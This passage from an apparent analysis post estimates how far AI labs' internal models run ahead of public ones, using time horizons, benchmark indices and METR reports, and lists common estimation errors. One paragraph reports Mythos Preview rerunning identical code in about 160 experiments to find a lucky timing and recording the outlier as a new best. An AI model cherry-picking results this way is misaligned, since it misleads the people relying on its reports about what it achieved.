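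The size of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic's interval for Mythos Preview extends 2.7 points below its score, so a true score at the low end would remove most of the 3.6-point miss. The interval is wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model at that level precisely. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates of Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's public index put the model roughly on trend, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months.

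The same doubt applies to converting the index into hours. The first blog post predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, reduced this to 33.8 hours. The model hadn't changed, but Anthropic had recalculated its scores, apparently using 11 tests instead of 25. Both predictions used Mythos Preview's own index score, which no outsider had in March. They suggest that its true horizon was 1.5 to 1.8 times the 23 hours in the table.

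The comparison also assumes that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model at the time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by May 19. Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's system card by then, so none of these companies seems to have had a much better model in reserve.

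The top of the range should leave room for a jump. If another model landed five months ahead of its trend, its time horizon would be about 2.3 times the usual estimate. One case doesn't justify moving the middle of the range by that much, and most models don't jump. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was only about one point above the old line. There is more reason to expect a jump from a new, larger class of model, and leaks suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to one.

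### Four common errors

An outsider can easily count the lag twice. METR's figure of at least 16 hours came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was already an internal model. Someone who added 105 days of progress to that figure to estimate Anthropic's best model in March would have counted the lag again, because the starting point already included it. Doubling the lag from 105 to 210 days raises the factor from 1.8 to 3.1. The same error can happen with METR's November assessment, because its data includes unreleased models. Its estimate of the pace can go into the formula, but its latest scores can't serve as the public starting point.

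Another error is to assume that a gap between models in one domain holds in another. Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's general index, but early versions of it failed to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network that Mythos Preview had completed. Ho built a separate index from about fifteen security benchmarks to judge how large a step Mythos Preview was in hacking. An outsider who has only a general score should use a wider range when estimating any particular skill.

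An average that includes failures is a much better input to an estimate than a list of successes, because the best result isn't typical. In one session, Mythos Preview reran identical code in most of about 160 extra experiments, looking for a lucky measurement. It reported a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as a new best. The difference was small, but people make similar mistakes with larger claims. In the first weeks of internal use, several people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

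Finally, an internal model may not be a finished product. Early scores can understate what the released model can do, as Mythos Preview's early hacking results did. An internal model may also be too expensive to offer widely or, like GPT-6.1, too unreliable to release at all. The formula estimates what a developer's staff can do with their best model today, but the public may get a better model, a weaker one or none.
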